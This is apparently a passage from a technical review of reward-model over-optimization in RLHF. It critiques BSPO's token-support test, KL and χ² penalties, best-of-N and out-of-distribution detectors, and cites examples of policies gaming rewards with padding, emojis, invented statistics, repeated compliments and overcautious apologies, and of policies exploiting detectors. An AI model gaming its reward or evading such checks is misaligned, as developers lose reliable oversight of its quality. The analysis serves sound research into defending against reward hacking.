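To test whether the reward model does worse on unsupported responses, Dai and colleagues trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and used its labels to train the proxy reward models. They then trained a policy against a proxy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept all the responses the policy wrote during training.

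They paired each of these responses with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy preferred the same one as the gold model. The table gives the proxy's accuracy in three training runs with different random seeds.

| Run | Supported responses | Unsupported responses | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
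| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

The paper's main text reports only the first of three runs, which has the largest difference in accuracy between supported and unsupported responses. The other two are in an appendix, and the difference in the second is about half as large. But in all three runs the proxy was less accurate on unsupported responses, and its accuracy on supported ones was similar to its accuracy on held-out preference data. The test therefore gives some indication of where the reward model goes wrong.

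Treating the test as a detector of wrong rankings shows how informative it is. On average over the three runs, the proxy wrongly ranked about 26% of the pairs with supported responses and 40% of those with unsupported ones. Among 1,000 pairs of each kind, flagging the unsupported responses would catch about 402 of the 661 wrong rankings (61%), but would also flag 598 of the 1,339 correct ones (45%). For a yes-or-no detector, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct rankings left unflagged, which here is (61% + 55%)/2 = 58%. With these two error rates, changing the mix of supported and unsupported responses would not raise this figure noticeably.

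The test is meant to recognize unfamiliar responses, and a reward model can rank an unfamiliar response correctly by luck, so this calculation is somewhat unfair. But Dai and colleagues don't report a more direct measure, such as AUROC or FPR@95, or compare the test with another detector, such as the average log-likelihood under β or a Mahalanobis distance. They compare BSPO with ensembles only by the policies that result from training. A direct comparison would be easy to run, since the lowest token probability in each response can serve as a continuous OOD score, with no fixed threshold.

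### Early and late responses

The accuracies in the table combine responses from the whole training run, and unsupported responses became more common as training went on. If the proxy's accuracy falls over time for a reason unrelated to support, unsupported responses will look harder to judge because more of them come from late in training.

Here is an invented example in which support makes no difference at all:

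| Stage | Supported responses | Unsupported responses | Proxy accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 800 | 200 | 78% |
| Late | 200 | 800 | 55% |

Combining the two stages gives an accuracy of 73.4% on supported responses and 59.6% on unsupported ones. The actual averages over the three runs were 74.1% and 59.8%. So differences in timing alone could produce the whole gap, although nothing shows that they did.

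The proxy's accuracy probably did fall during training. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies to write summaries and tracked a proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses. With a standard training algorithm, accuracy dropped toward 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. They didn't separate supported from unsupported responses, so the cause is unclear. A growing share of unsupported responses may have lowered the accuracy, or prolonged optimization may have caused both the growing share and the drop.

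The choice of comparison pairs also makes a late decline in the proxy's accuracy likely. After enough training, the proxy probably scores almost every response from the policy above the initial model's response, since training has been raising the policy's rewards. The proxy's accuracy is then the share of cases in which the gold model also scores the policy's response higher. Over-optimization reduces that share by making the policy's responses worse, so accuracy would fall even if improbable tokens had nothing to do with the over-optimization.

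Dai and colleagues also counted unsupported tokens during training and found that, under other training methods, the number rose sharply when over-optimization set in. This is consistent with their explanation, but unsupported tokens and over-optimization could both increase over a training run without one causing the other. A stronger test would compare supported and unsupported responses from the same training step. If the proxy were still much less accurate on the unsupported ones, timing couldn't explain the difference.

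### Long responses and chance tokens

Length is a second confounder, because longer responses have more chances to contain an improbable token. If each token of a normal response has a 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold, the share of normal responses that the test wrongly flags is

1 − 0.999^T

where T is the number of tokens (again treating them as independent). This is about 10% for a response of 100 tokens, 26% for 300 and 40% for 512.

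With standard PPO, responses got longer during training and approached the policy's maximum length. Dai and colleagues plot average lengths on a scale from about 100 to 300 tokens. At the assumed error rate, growing from 100 to 300 tokens would nearly triple the share of false alarms, even if the policy's word choice stayed as normal as before. The average number of unsupported tokens per response would also triple. Dividing that number by response length would correct for the added length.

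Length may also be connected to the reward model's mistakes. If the proxy overrates long answers, it will misjudge them more often, and the test will also flag them more often, even if the flagged tokens have nothing to do with the mistakes. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length would show how much the test adds to counting tokens.

Some improbable tokens also come from random sampling. In the BSPO experiments, the policy wrote its responses at a temperature of 1.2, and any temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. For example, suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among a thousand others. It picks one of those thousand 1% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 6.4% of the time at 1.2. If β gives those tokens similarly low probabilities, each pick makes the response unsupported, even though the policy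 hasn't learned any exploit.

This doesn't explain why unsupported responses became more common, since the temperature stayed the same. But it does mean the unsupported group probably mixes responses where the policy has learned something strange with responses where it sampled something unlikely by chance. If the reward model judges the second kind well, the test's accuracy figures understate how badly the reward model judges the first.

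### Familiar tokens in unfamiliar responses

The support test can also miss unfamiliar responses, because it checks only whether each token could plausibly follow the ones before it. If 20 tokens are supported at each of 100 positions, they can form about 10¹³⁰ responses, all of which pass the test. The preference data contain about 60,000 responses, so most of the responses that pass will be unlike any that annotators compared.

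For example, a policy may learn to support every answer with an invented statistic. "Studies show that" is a common phrase, and each digit of a made-up percentage is plausible in context. An argument can also use familiar phrases at every step and reach a conclusion that nobody in the preference data defended. The test flags neither case, because no individual token is improbable.

Repetition, which perplexity failed to detect in tests by Arora and colleagues, is also likely to pass, because β will usually give repeated words probabilities well above 10⁻⁴. If a policy writes the same compliment ten times, only the first copy may need to be supported, and the later copies may be even more probable than the first.

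The test also doesn't check whether the prompt is familiar, because it uses only the probability of the response given the prompt. Even if all the comparisons were about English coding questions, ScoreLM might still predict a Portuguese sonnet well enough, because of its pretraining, for every token to pass. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an out-of-distribution prompt may have no in-distribution response, and they leave this problem to future work. For now, the test is best suited to response shift, where only the responses change.

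### Whether the method avoids outlier data

Dai and colleagues fit ScoreLM only to preference data, so their detector, like the energy score and the single-layer Mahalanobis distance, doesn't train on outliers. It does depend on pretraining, because 60,000 responses alone would give the model little basis for telling a new but ordinary sentence from a strange one.

Tuning the threshold can also bring in information about outliers, though less visibly. A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that produces the best policy is relying on a gold model or people to judge responses written during training, including the over-optimized ones. Ono and colleagues, who used BSPO as a baseline, chose every method's settings this way, by how often the gold model preferred the resulting policy's responses. This is tuning on outliers in much the same sense as ODIN's tuning, even though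 nobody labels a response as an outlier. A developer can avoid it by keeping the threshold at 10⁻⁴, provided this value suits the new data and model as well as it suited the original experiments.

A developer could also set the threshold using only normal data, so that 5% of held-out preference responses contain a token below it. For 300-token responses, that would allow about one false alarm per 5,800 tokens. Dai and colleagues don't report what share of held-out preference responses their own threshold flags, although measuring this would require no outliers.

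## Does acting on the support test during training prevent over-optimization?

Dai and colleagues use the support test during training. Their method, BSPO, gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and can't try new ones.

### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

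Over-optimization of a reward model has the same structure as a problem that arises when a program learns a treatment policy from hospital records. The program uses records of which drugs patients received and how they fared to estimate the value of every drug, including drugs that no doctor prescribed for the condition. Some of those estimates will be too high, and a policy that picks the drug with the highest estimate will tend to choose those drugs. Because the records are fixed, there are no new outcomes to correct the mistake. For a reward model, preference data takes the place of the records.

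A common remedy is to penalize the policy when its action probabilities differ from those in the log. In *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu et al. (2022) argue that this penalty may not keep the policy away from unfamiliar actions. Their method, SPOT, estimates how probable each action was in the log and directly penalizes the policy for choosing improbable ones.

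Suppose doctors prescribed drug A 99% of the time and drug B almost all of the remaining 1%, and B works better. A policy that always prescribes B has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from the doctors' policy, so a KL penalty discourages it. But the records include outcomes for patients on B, and a support constraint with a threshold of 0.1% allows B. Another policy copies the doctors but gives 1% of patients drug C, which the doctors prescribed with a probability of one in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 0.08, although the records contain almost no data on C.

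### The behavior-supported Bellman operator

SPOT adds its penalty to the policy's objective, whereas BSPO changes the values from which the policy learns. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to the text s. Standard training repeatedly replaces Q with

TQ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

This rule is called the Bellman operator. Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the text after adding a, a′ is the next token that the policy draws, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. In RLHF, the immediate reward is usually zero until the last token, which receives the reward model's score.

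The behavior-supported Bellman operator treats unsupported tokens differently:

- T_β Q(s, a) = TQ(s, a) if β(a | s) > 0
- T_β Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise

In theory, Q_min is r_min / (1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. In the experiments, the minimum was −15.

In this invented example, answers are two tokens long and rewards are not discounted. The policy begins with "Yes" or "No". After "No" it always writes a full stop, for a reward of 3. After "Yes" it writes a full stop half the time, for a reward of 4, and an emoji half the time, for a reward of 7. The emoji is unsupported, and the reward of 7 is an overestimate.

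| Token | Ordinary value | Behavior-supported value |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop after "Yes" | 4 | 4 |
| Emoji after "Yes" | 7 | −15 |
| "Yes" as first token | 5.5 | −5.5 |
| "No" as first token | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary training favors "Yes" followed by the emoji. BSPO gives the emoji a low value, but at first this also makes "Yes" look worse than "No", even though the best supported answer begins with "Yes". If p is the probability of the emoji after "Yes", the value of "Yes" is 4 − 19p, which exceeds the value of "No" (3) once p falls below about 5%.

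Dai and colleagues write that their method penalizes out-of-distribution values without affecting in-distribution ones. This is true once the policy has stopped choosing unsupported tokens. Until then, the penalty also lowers the value of supported tokens that often lead to unsupported ones. This is consistent with one of their theorems, under which the value of a supported token can lie anywhere between Q_min and its ordinary value.

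BSPO trains a network V(s) to predict the value of the text so far, as PPO normally does. If the last token was unsupported, the training target is −15 instead of the usual estimate. Minimum values from −10 to −25 produced similar training curves, so the exact number seems to matter little as long as it is low enough.

### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and colleagues prove that applying the operator repeatedly leads to a single set of values. Each application makes any two candidate value functions equal on unsupported tokens and reduces their difference on supported tokens to at most γ times their previous largest difference, so the differences eventually vanish. They also prove that if each policy update picks the highest-valued token everywhere, the policy becomes supported and improves until it reaches the best supported policy.

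"Best" here means the highest expected score from the reward model. The proof doesn't involve true quality. If the reward model overrates long answers, and annotators saw plenty of them, the theorem guarantees progress toward long answers. The result is still useful because it shows that the penalty doesn't stop the policy from finding the highest-scoring supported responses. Whether those responses are good depends on how accurately the reward model scores them.

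The proofs also assume exact values, an exact β and a policy that can choose its token freely at every position. A neural network trained on sampled responses only approximates these conditions, so the guarantee applies to an idealized version of BSPO.

### The original experiments

For their main experiments, Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, against each of their three proxy reward models, and used the gold model to measure true quality. They compared BSPO with five other methods:

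- PPO without any safeguard
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at a fixed level
- the lowest reward from an ensemble of four reward models
- the uncertainty-weighted reward from such an ensemble

Constrained PPO requires an estimate of the proxy reward at which over-optimization begins. Dai and colleagues ran PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold score started to fall, and used the most conservative value. Choosing it this way requires gold judgments of over-optimized responses, so it's a form of tuning on outliers. Even so, the gold score kept changing after the proxy reward had settled near its target, so responses with similar proxy rewards can differ considerably in quality.

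With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended highest, while most of the other methods over-optimized. BSPO also did best in two variations tested with the 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. In one, 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong. In the other, the proxy was trained on only 20,000 comparisons from a different dataset, AlpacaFarm, and ordinary PPO and the worst-case ensemble began to over-optimize earlier.

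Unlike the other methods, BSPO kept the number of unsupported tokens per response low throughout the run. This shows that the penalty changed the policy's behavior as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the responses stayed similar to the reward model's training data, because the penalty and the count both rely on the same estimate of β. A policy can learn to exploit a detector's errors just as it can learn to exploit a reward model's. Checking BSPO's responses with a different detector, such as a feature distance, would help rule this out.

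Part of the benefit may come from shorter responses. BSPO's responses stayed moderate in length, unlike PPO's, even though BSPO doesn't explicitly control length. Every extra token is another chance to receive a value of −15, so the support penalty also works as a mild length penalty. Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they didn't compare BSPO with the much simpler method of adding an ordinary length penalty to PPO.

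### Judging the policies with GPT-4o

All these scores come from a gold model that is itself a reward model, so Dai and colleagues ran another test with GPT-4o in place of human judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original UltraFeedback labels, used it to train policies with three methods, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses after 79 and 158 training steps. They summarized the comparisons as Elo ratings. The initial policy was rated 1178.30.

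| Method | Elo, step 79 | Elo, step 158 | Win rate against initial policy, step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1181.77 | 1164.17 | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 1201.77 | 1195.39 | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1224.92 | 1253.68 | 61.5% |

PPO ended slightly below where it started, while BSPO was still improving. In direct comparisons at step 158, BSPO won 63.1% of the time against PPO and 56.8% against the ensemble. These differences are moderate and were reported without error bars, but they point in the same direction as the gold scores. The test left out the KL penalty, the safeguard most developers already use.

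Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference data, won 62.3% of comparisons with PPO but only 26.3% with BSPO. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so it avoids this form of over-optimization, but it also can't learn from new responses that the policy tries.

### An independent test

BSPO did much worse in a comparison by another team. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 updates with each method and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. Their own method, DRRO, gives a bonus to responses that score highly but are still improbable under the policy. GRPO is a variant of PPO that compares responses within a group instead of learning a value function. The table gives the improvement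 in reward over the initial policy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |

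BSPO reached a higher proxy reward than PPO and moved farther from the initial policy, but its gold reward peaked lower, even though PPO had no safeguard against over-optimization. The ensembles and InfoRM also fell short of PPO, so the setup may be as responsible for the result as BSPO is.

BSPO is also not quite meant to improve the peak. A developer without a gold model can't tell when the peak occurs, and may prefer a method that peaks lower but doesn't decline afterward. However, Wang and colleagues observe that all the methods could deteriorate after the policy moves too far from the initial one.

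Several differences from the original experiments might explain the disagreement. ScoreLM originally supplied both the reward and β, but here it was used only to test support. The reward came from a separate model, a version of the OpenAssistant reward model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned, and ScoreLM's training data may not have covered everything the reward model had learned from.

Responses were also limited to 128 tokens instead of 512, and the policy sampled at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 1.2, with the least likely tokens excluded. These settings would produce fewer unsupported tokens by chance, so BSPO would have less to penalize. Each team also compared its own new method with other people's, so it probably tuned its own more carefully.

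The way PPO assigns credit to tokens could also weaken the penalty on unsupported tokens. In the published BSPO algorithm, the target of −15 applies only to the text right after an unsupported token, and returns to normal after the next supported token. Suppose the values along a response go from 2 to −15 and back to 2, and the final reward is 2. PPO gives the unsupported token −17 for the drop, plus a fraction of the +17 for the later rise. At a fraction of 0.95, which Wang and colleagues used for ordinary PPO, the unsupported token's total is −0.85, while the supported token after it gets +17.

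Dai and colleagues don't list this fraction among their settings. The calculation follows from their formulas. Their unsupported-token counts show that the penalty worked in their runs, but a different fraction could weaken it considerably.

BSPO also depends on a value function, which GRPO doesn't have. A developer using GRPO would have to apply the support test another way, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every unsupported response.

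### How the KL penalty differs

The KL penalty also constrains the policy. It depends on the likelihood ratio between the policy and the reference model, so it keeps the policy close to the reference model regardless of which responses annotators compared.

Dai and colleagues tested several strengths of the KL penalty. With the penalty, the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed near its starting point, whereas with BSPO it kept rising as the policy moved farther away. They conclude that the reward model is reliable well beyond the neighborhood of the initial policy. But their published algorithm for BSPO also includes a KL penalty, and the settings they list don't include its strength, so it is hard to tell how much the support test achieves alone.

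Wang and colleagues raise a more general objection to KL penalties. Restricting the policy limits the damage a faulty reward can do, but the policy still maximizes that reward within the permitted region. The objection also applies to BSPO. Restricting the policy to a region around the preference data helps only to the extent that the reward model's errors lie outside that region.

### The χ² penalty and best-of-N

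A KL penalty can also fail to stop a rare exploit because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. The χ² divergence uses the square of the ratio:

χ² = Σ_y π_ref(y) [π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1]²

This connects directly to the reward model's errors. If e(y) is the reward of response y minus its true quality, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(E_ref[e²])

The left side is the average error on the policy's responses, and the last factor is the typical error on the reference model's responses. So if the reward model is accurate on typical reference responses and χ² is small, the policy can't gain much from overestimates.

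With a penalty of (λ/2)χ², the ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

max(0, (R(y) − c) / λ)

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor grows linearly with the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

Suppose ordinary responses have a reward of 1, and an exploit with a reference probability of 0.1% has a reward of 3. With λ = 0.2, the KL-penalized policy multiplies the exploit's weight relative to ordinary responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and produces the exploit 96% of the time. The χ²-penalized policy multiplies the exploit's probability by 11 and produces it 1.1% of the time. (Using the same λ is reasonable because λ × KL and (λ/2)χ² are nearly equal for small changes to the policy.) The KL-penalized policy has a KL divergence of only 6.4 from the reference model, but its χ² is about 914.

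Best-of-N selects the exploit whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1% of the time with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000. A χ²-penalized selection can use extra samples safely. It draws responses from the reference model and accepts each with probability proportional to its factor, so more samples bring the result closer to the target of 1.1%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) analyzes a method of this kind and proves that its performance doesn't decline as N grows, whereas large N can cause reward hacking under best-of-N.

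The χ² penalty needs no outlier data and no estimate of β. But it is also centered on the reference model, so its protection depends on how accurately the reward model scores that model's responses. If annotators compared responses from other models, a small χ² may keep the policy close to responses that the reward model already scores inaccurately.

### Softer penalties for unsupported actions

BSPO's penalty changes abruptly at the threshold. A token with a behavior probability of 0.00011 keeps its ordinary value, while one with 0.00009 gets a value of −15. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses this problem for a method with a similar jump. A small error in the estimated probability can switch the whole penalty on or off, so the method needs a more accurate estimate than SPOT, whose penalty changes gradually near the boundary.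 BSPO's jump is a reason to doubt that a small ScoreLM, trained mainly to predict rewards, is the best source of β.

A gradual penalty would still treat every unsupported action as bad. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate harmful unfamiliar actions from promising ones in offline reinforcement learning. Its method, DOSER, adds noise to an action and measures how well a diffusion model reconstructs it. An action counts as unfamiliar if its reconstruction error exceeds a given percentile of the errors on the training data, so setting the threshold requires no outlier data.

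DOSER then predicts the situation that would follow an unfamiliar action. If that situation is familiar, and at least as valuable as the one after the best familiar action, the action gets a bonus. Otherwise, training pushes the action's value toward the minimum. On standard offline reinforcement learning benchmarks, DOSER outperformed earlier methods, especially when the logged behavior was poor.

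For text, the second step would be partly easier because adding a token to a response has a known result. This step could allow a rare surname at the start of a biography if everything after it is ordinary. But the values would come from the reward model, whose overestimates are the original problem. In the two-token example, the emoji's reward of 7 is higher than the full stop's 4, so the emoji would pass the value check, and only the familiarity check could reject it.

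## Is an unfamiliar response the same as a wrongly scored one?

Detectors look for responses unlike the preference data, but developers mainly want to know which rewards are wrong. Suppose annotators compared ordinary prose answers to everyday questions, and a user asks how long to boil an egg. All four combinations of familiarity and accuracy are possible:

| | Scored about right | Scored wrongly |
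|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A short, correct answer gets a good reward | The same answer with three paragraphs of padding gets a better one |
| Unfamiliar | A correct answer in the form of a limerick gets a good reward | A correct answer followed by a page of gibberish gets a better one |

The level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt, so a score can only be wrong relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The padded answer's score is wrong because it is higher than the short answer's, even though the short answer is better.

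### What a perfect detector would miss

A perfect OOD detector would flag everything in the bottom row of the table, including the limerick, and nothing in the top row, which includes the padding.

Suppose a policy writes 800 familiar responses, of which the reward model scores 10% wrongly, and 200 unfamiliar ones, of which it scores 40% wrongly. Each group then contains 80 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar responses rejects all 200, which catches half of the errors but also removes 120 responses with correct scores. Its AUROC is 100% for detecting unfamiliar responses but only 68% for detecting errors. If the 80 familiar errors are overestimates, further optimization will favor them. Rejecting the 120 correctly scored responses also hurts training, because reinforcement learning is supposed to find better responses than the ones annotators saw.

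Researchers who build monitors for safety-critical systems have made the same distinction. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the model gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. In their experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected OOD inputs did not identify the one that caught errors best. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a classifier usually misclassifies some of its own training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors.

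Many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity accurately either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as outliers. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because training had never required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Similarly, if a reward model's training never required it to tell real citations from invented ones, both could produce the same features and the same reward. A detector that measures distances between those features then couldn't tell them apart.

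Some features separate outliers from normal data, but Li and colleagues found that which features are useful depends on the outliers. Keeping only the most relevant features of classifiers trained on ImageNet raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But in one case, the features chosen for one set of outliers made detection worse on two others.

### Closer to the data, but with more disagreement

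Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report a case in which two measures of familiarity moved in opposite directions. They used DPO, in which a coefficient controls how closely the policy stays to its reference model. Papers usually call this coefficient β, but here β refers to the behavior distribution, so this report uses λ, as it does for the KL penalty.

The researchers trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO on UltraFeedback, setting λ to 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each copy further on grade-school math problems, where the reward was the average score of three small reward models trained on random resamples of UltraFeedback. They measured true quality by the share of correct final answers.

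They measured distance from the training data by averaging one reward model's internal features over the tokens of each response. They then took the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between that average and the average features of a sample of UltraFeedback responses. The distance fell from about 0.175 at the lowest λ to 0.163 at the highest. But the standard deviation of the three rewards rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09, so the ensemble's rewards differed most for the policy that seemed closest to the data.

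The rank correlations with λ were −1.00 for distance and +1.00 for disagreement, but each was calculated from only three settings of λ. With three values in random order, a rank correlation of +1 or −1 occurs a third of the time. Sahoo and colleagues also measured distance before the second stage of training, whereas the disagreement appears to be an average over that stage, so the two measures may describe different responses.

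Distance from an average is also a crude measure of familiarity. Suppose half the training responses have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), for an average of (0.5, 0.5). A new response with features (1, 1) has a cosine distance of 0 from that average, although no training response looks like it. Each training response has a distance of 0.29.

Sahoo and colleagues measured reward hacking by how much faster the reward grew than accuracy:

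G(t) = reward(t) / |reward(0)| − accuracy(t) / |accuracy(0)|

Both denominators include a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The positive values of G over the run summed to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 at the three settings, so hacking appeared to increase with λ.

However, G was negative for most of each run, so accuracy grew faster than the reward relative to their starting values. At the lowest λ, G reached about −3 million, perhaps because the policy solved no problems in its first batch, leaving only the tiny constant as the denominator for accuracy. If that constant is the usual rounding limit of about 0.00000012, an accuracy of 36% later in the run would give a value of −3 million. Almost any correct answer would then make G very negative, and since the total ignores negative values, this run would seem to have little hacking whatever the policy did.

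The proposed cause also has little support. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high λ makes the policy's responses less varied, but entropy was nearly the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82), and the proof in their appendix implies that entropy rises with λ. The second-stage penalty was also proportional to λ, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cautious training causes reward hacking. It does illustrate that a feature distance and an ensemble can give opposite results, and neither measures the reward model's error directly.

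### Errors on familiar responses

Reward models make many mistakes on ordinary text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,024 pairs of UltraFeedback responses, and the model agreed with the labels on 72.3% of the pairs. These are typical assistant responses, though they may not match the model's training data exactly. Noisy labels may explain some of the disagreements but not all of them, because versions of the model that were adapted during policy training and also used the policy's internal features reached 77.4% and 78.6%. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the reward model also ranked about a quarter of the supported responses wrongly.

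A reward model can score familiar responses wrongly because training can leave it with a simple rule that is only usually right. If the longer response is better in 70% of familiar pairs and the model scores only by length, it ranks the other 30% wrongly. *AutoRule* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which training a policy only to write longer responses worked about as well as training it with a learned reward model. Formatting can have a similar effect, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* lists markdown, emojis and certain phrases among the patterns that policies exploit.

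More comparisons of the same kind will correct a learned rule such as "longer answers are better" only if the labels contradict it. If annotators prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, the reward model predicts their choices correctly and still overrates padding.

The reward model that overrated apologies, also from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, probably made this kind of mistake. It learned the preference during training, so its preference data presumably contained apologies. These may have come from refusals. If annotators prefer "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that" to instructions for something dangerous, apologies predict their choices, and the reward model may reward apologies on harmless prompts too. The paper gives no measurements for this case, so it shows that the problem can happen but not how often.

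An OOD score for a single response may miss a change in the policy's overall behavior. If 5% of the responses in the preference data apologize and 80% of the policy's do, comparing the two shares reveals the change. Each apology may still look familiar, because it is a plausible way to begin an answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives similarly ordinary examples of reward hacking, including an overcautious refusal that begins "I'm sorry, I cannot" and a wordy answer about Christmas that ends with good wishes for the year.

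Internal features may still help to identify such responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compares a language model's features for responses to 100 prompts, with eight over-optimized and eight normal responses per prompt, sorted by hand. The average cosine similarity was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among over-optimized ones and 0.45 between the two groups. But a developer who finds two groups still needs labeled examples of over-optimized responses, a form of outlier data, to know which group is bad.

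### Why DPO's likelihood ratio is a reward

DPO also produces a likelihood ratio, which is easy to confuse with a familiarity score. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

R(x, y) = λ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. DPO puts the remaining ratio, which is the policy's implicit reward, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly.

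A model of β learns from both preferred and rejected responses, while DPO raises the ratio for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The table sets λ = 0.1 and uses invented probabilities for three responses that were equally likely under the reference model.

| Response | Reference | β | DPO policy | log (β / reference) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred in training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.14 |
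| Rejected in training | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| Unlike the training data | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 0.00 |

The first two responses are equally familiar, but their implicit rewards have opposite signs. The unfamiliar response gets a higher implicit reward than the rejected one only because training did not change its probability. A developer who used the implicit reward to detect outliers would flag familiar bad answers and might accept unfamiliar ones.

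The implicit reward is therefore another reward model, and it can be wrong on unfamiliar responses too. In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared it with ordinary reward models built on the same language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training set, the two were about equally accurate, with the ordinary reward model doing better in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it did better in over 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of shift, they report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

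The difference also affected the trained policies. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model through repeated rounds of DPO, using one of the two reward models to label new responses in each round. Over two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 5.9% to 13.9% with labels from the ordinary reward model, and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward. Later work found that models without a scoring layer were less robust to changes in wording but no less robust to changes of domain, so the size of the disadvantage probably depends on the type of shift.

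### Testing whether a detector predicts errors

Response length and training stage can make any detector seem to predict errors, as they may have done for the support test. A better evaluation would compare responses with the same reward, length and training stage.

Comparing responses with equal rewards also makes the error easier to measure. If responses a and b answer the same prompt, with rewards R and true qualities q, the difference between their errors is

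(R_a − q_a) − (R_b − q_b) = q_b − q_a when R_a = R_b

The more overrated response is then the worse one. The reward and the gold score don't have to be on a common scale, and the arbitrary level of each prompt's rewards cancels out.

To run the test, a developer could save the policy at several points in training and draw many responses to each prompt from each version. They would pair responses with nearly equal rewards and lengths, have people pick the worse response in each pair, and count how often that response had the higher OOD score, which would be 50% by chance. Telling a detector that is right 55% of the time from chance takes about 400 independent pairs, so the test is affordable for strong detectors but expensive for weak ones. A gold model would be cheaper than people, but if it shares the proxy's preference for padding or apologies, it will miss those errors. Tasks with known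 answers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what an assistant does.

Pairs with high rewards deserve the most attention because optimization selects high-reward responses. A detector that finds errors only among responses with middling rewards may do nothing to prevent over-optimization.

If the developer then uses the detector as a penalty during training, they have to repeat the test on the new policy's responses, because the policy may have learned to exploit the detector's errors too.
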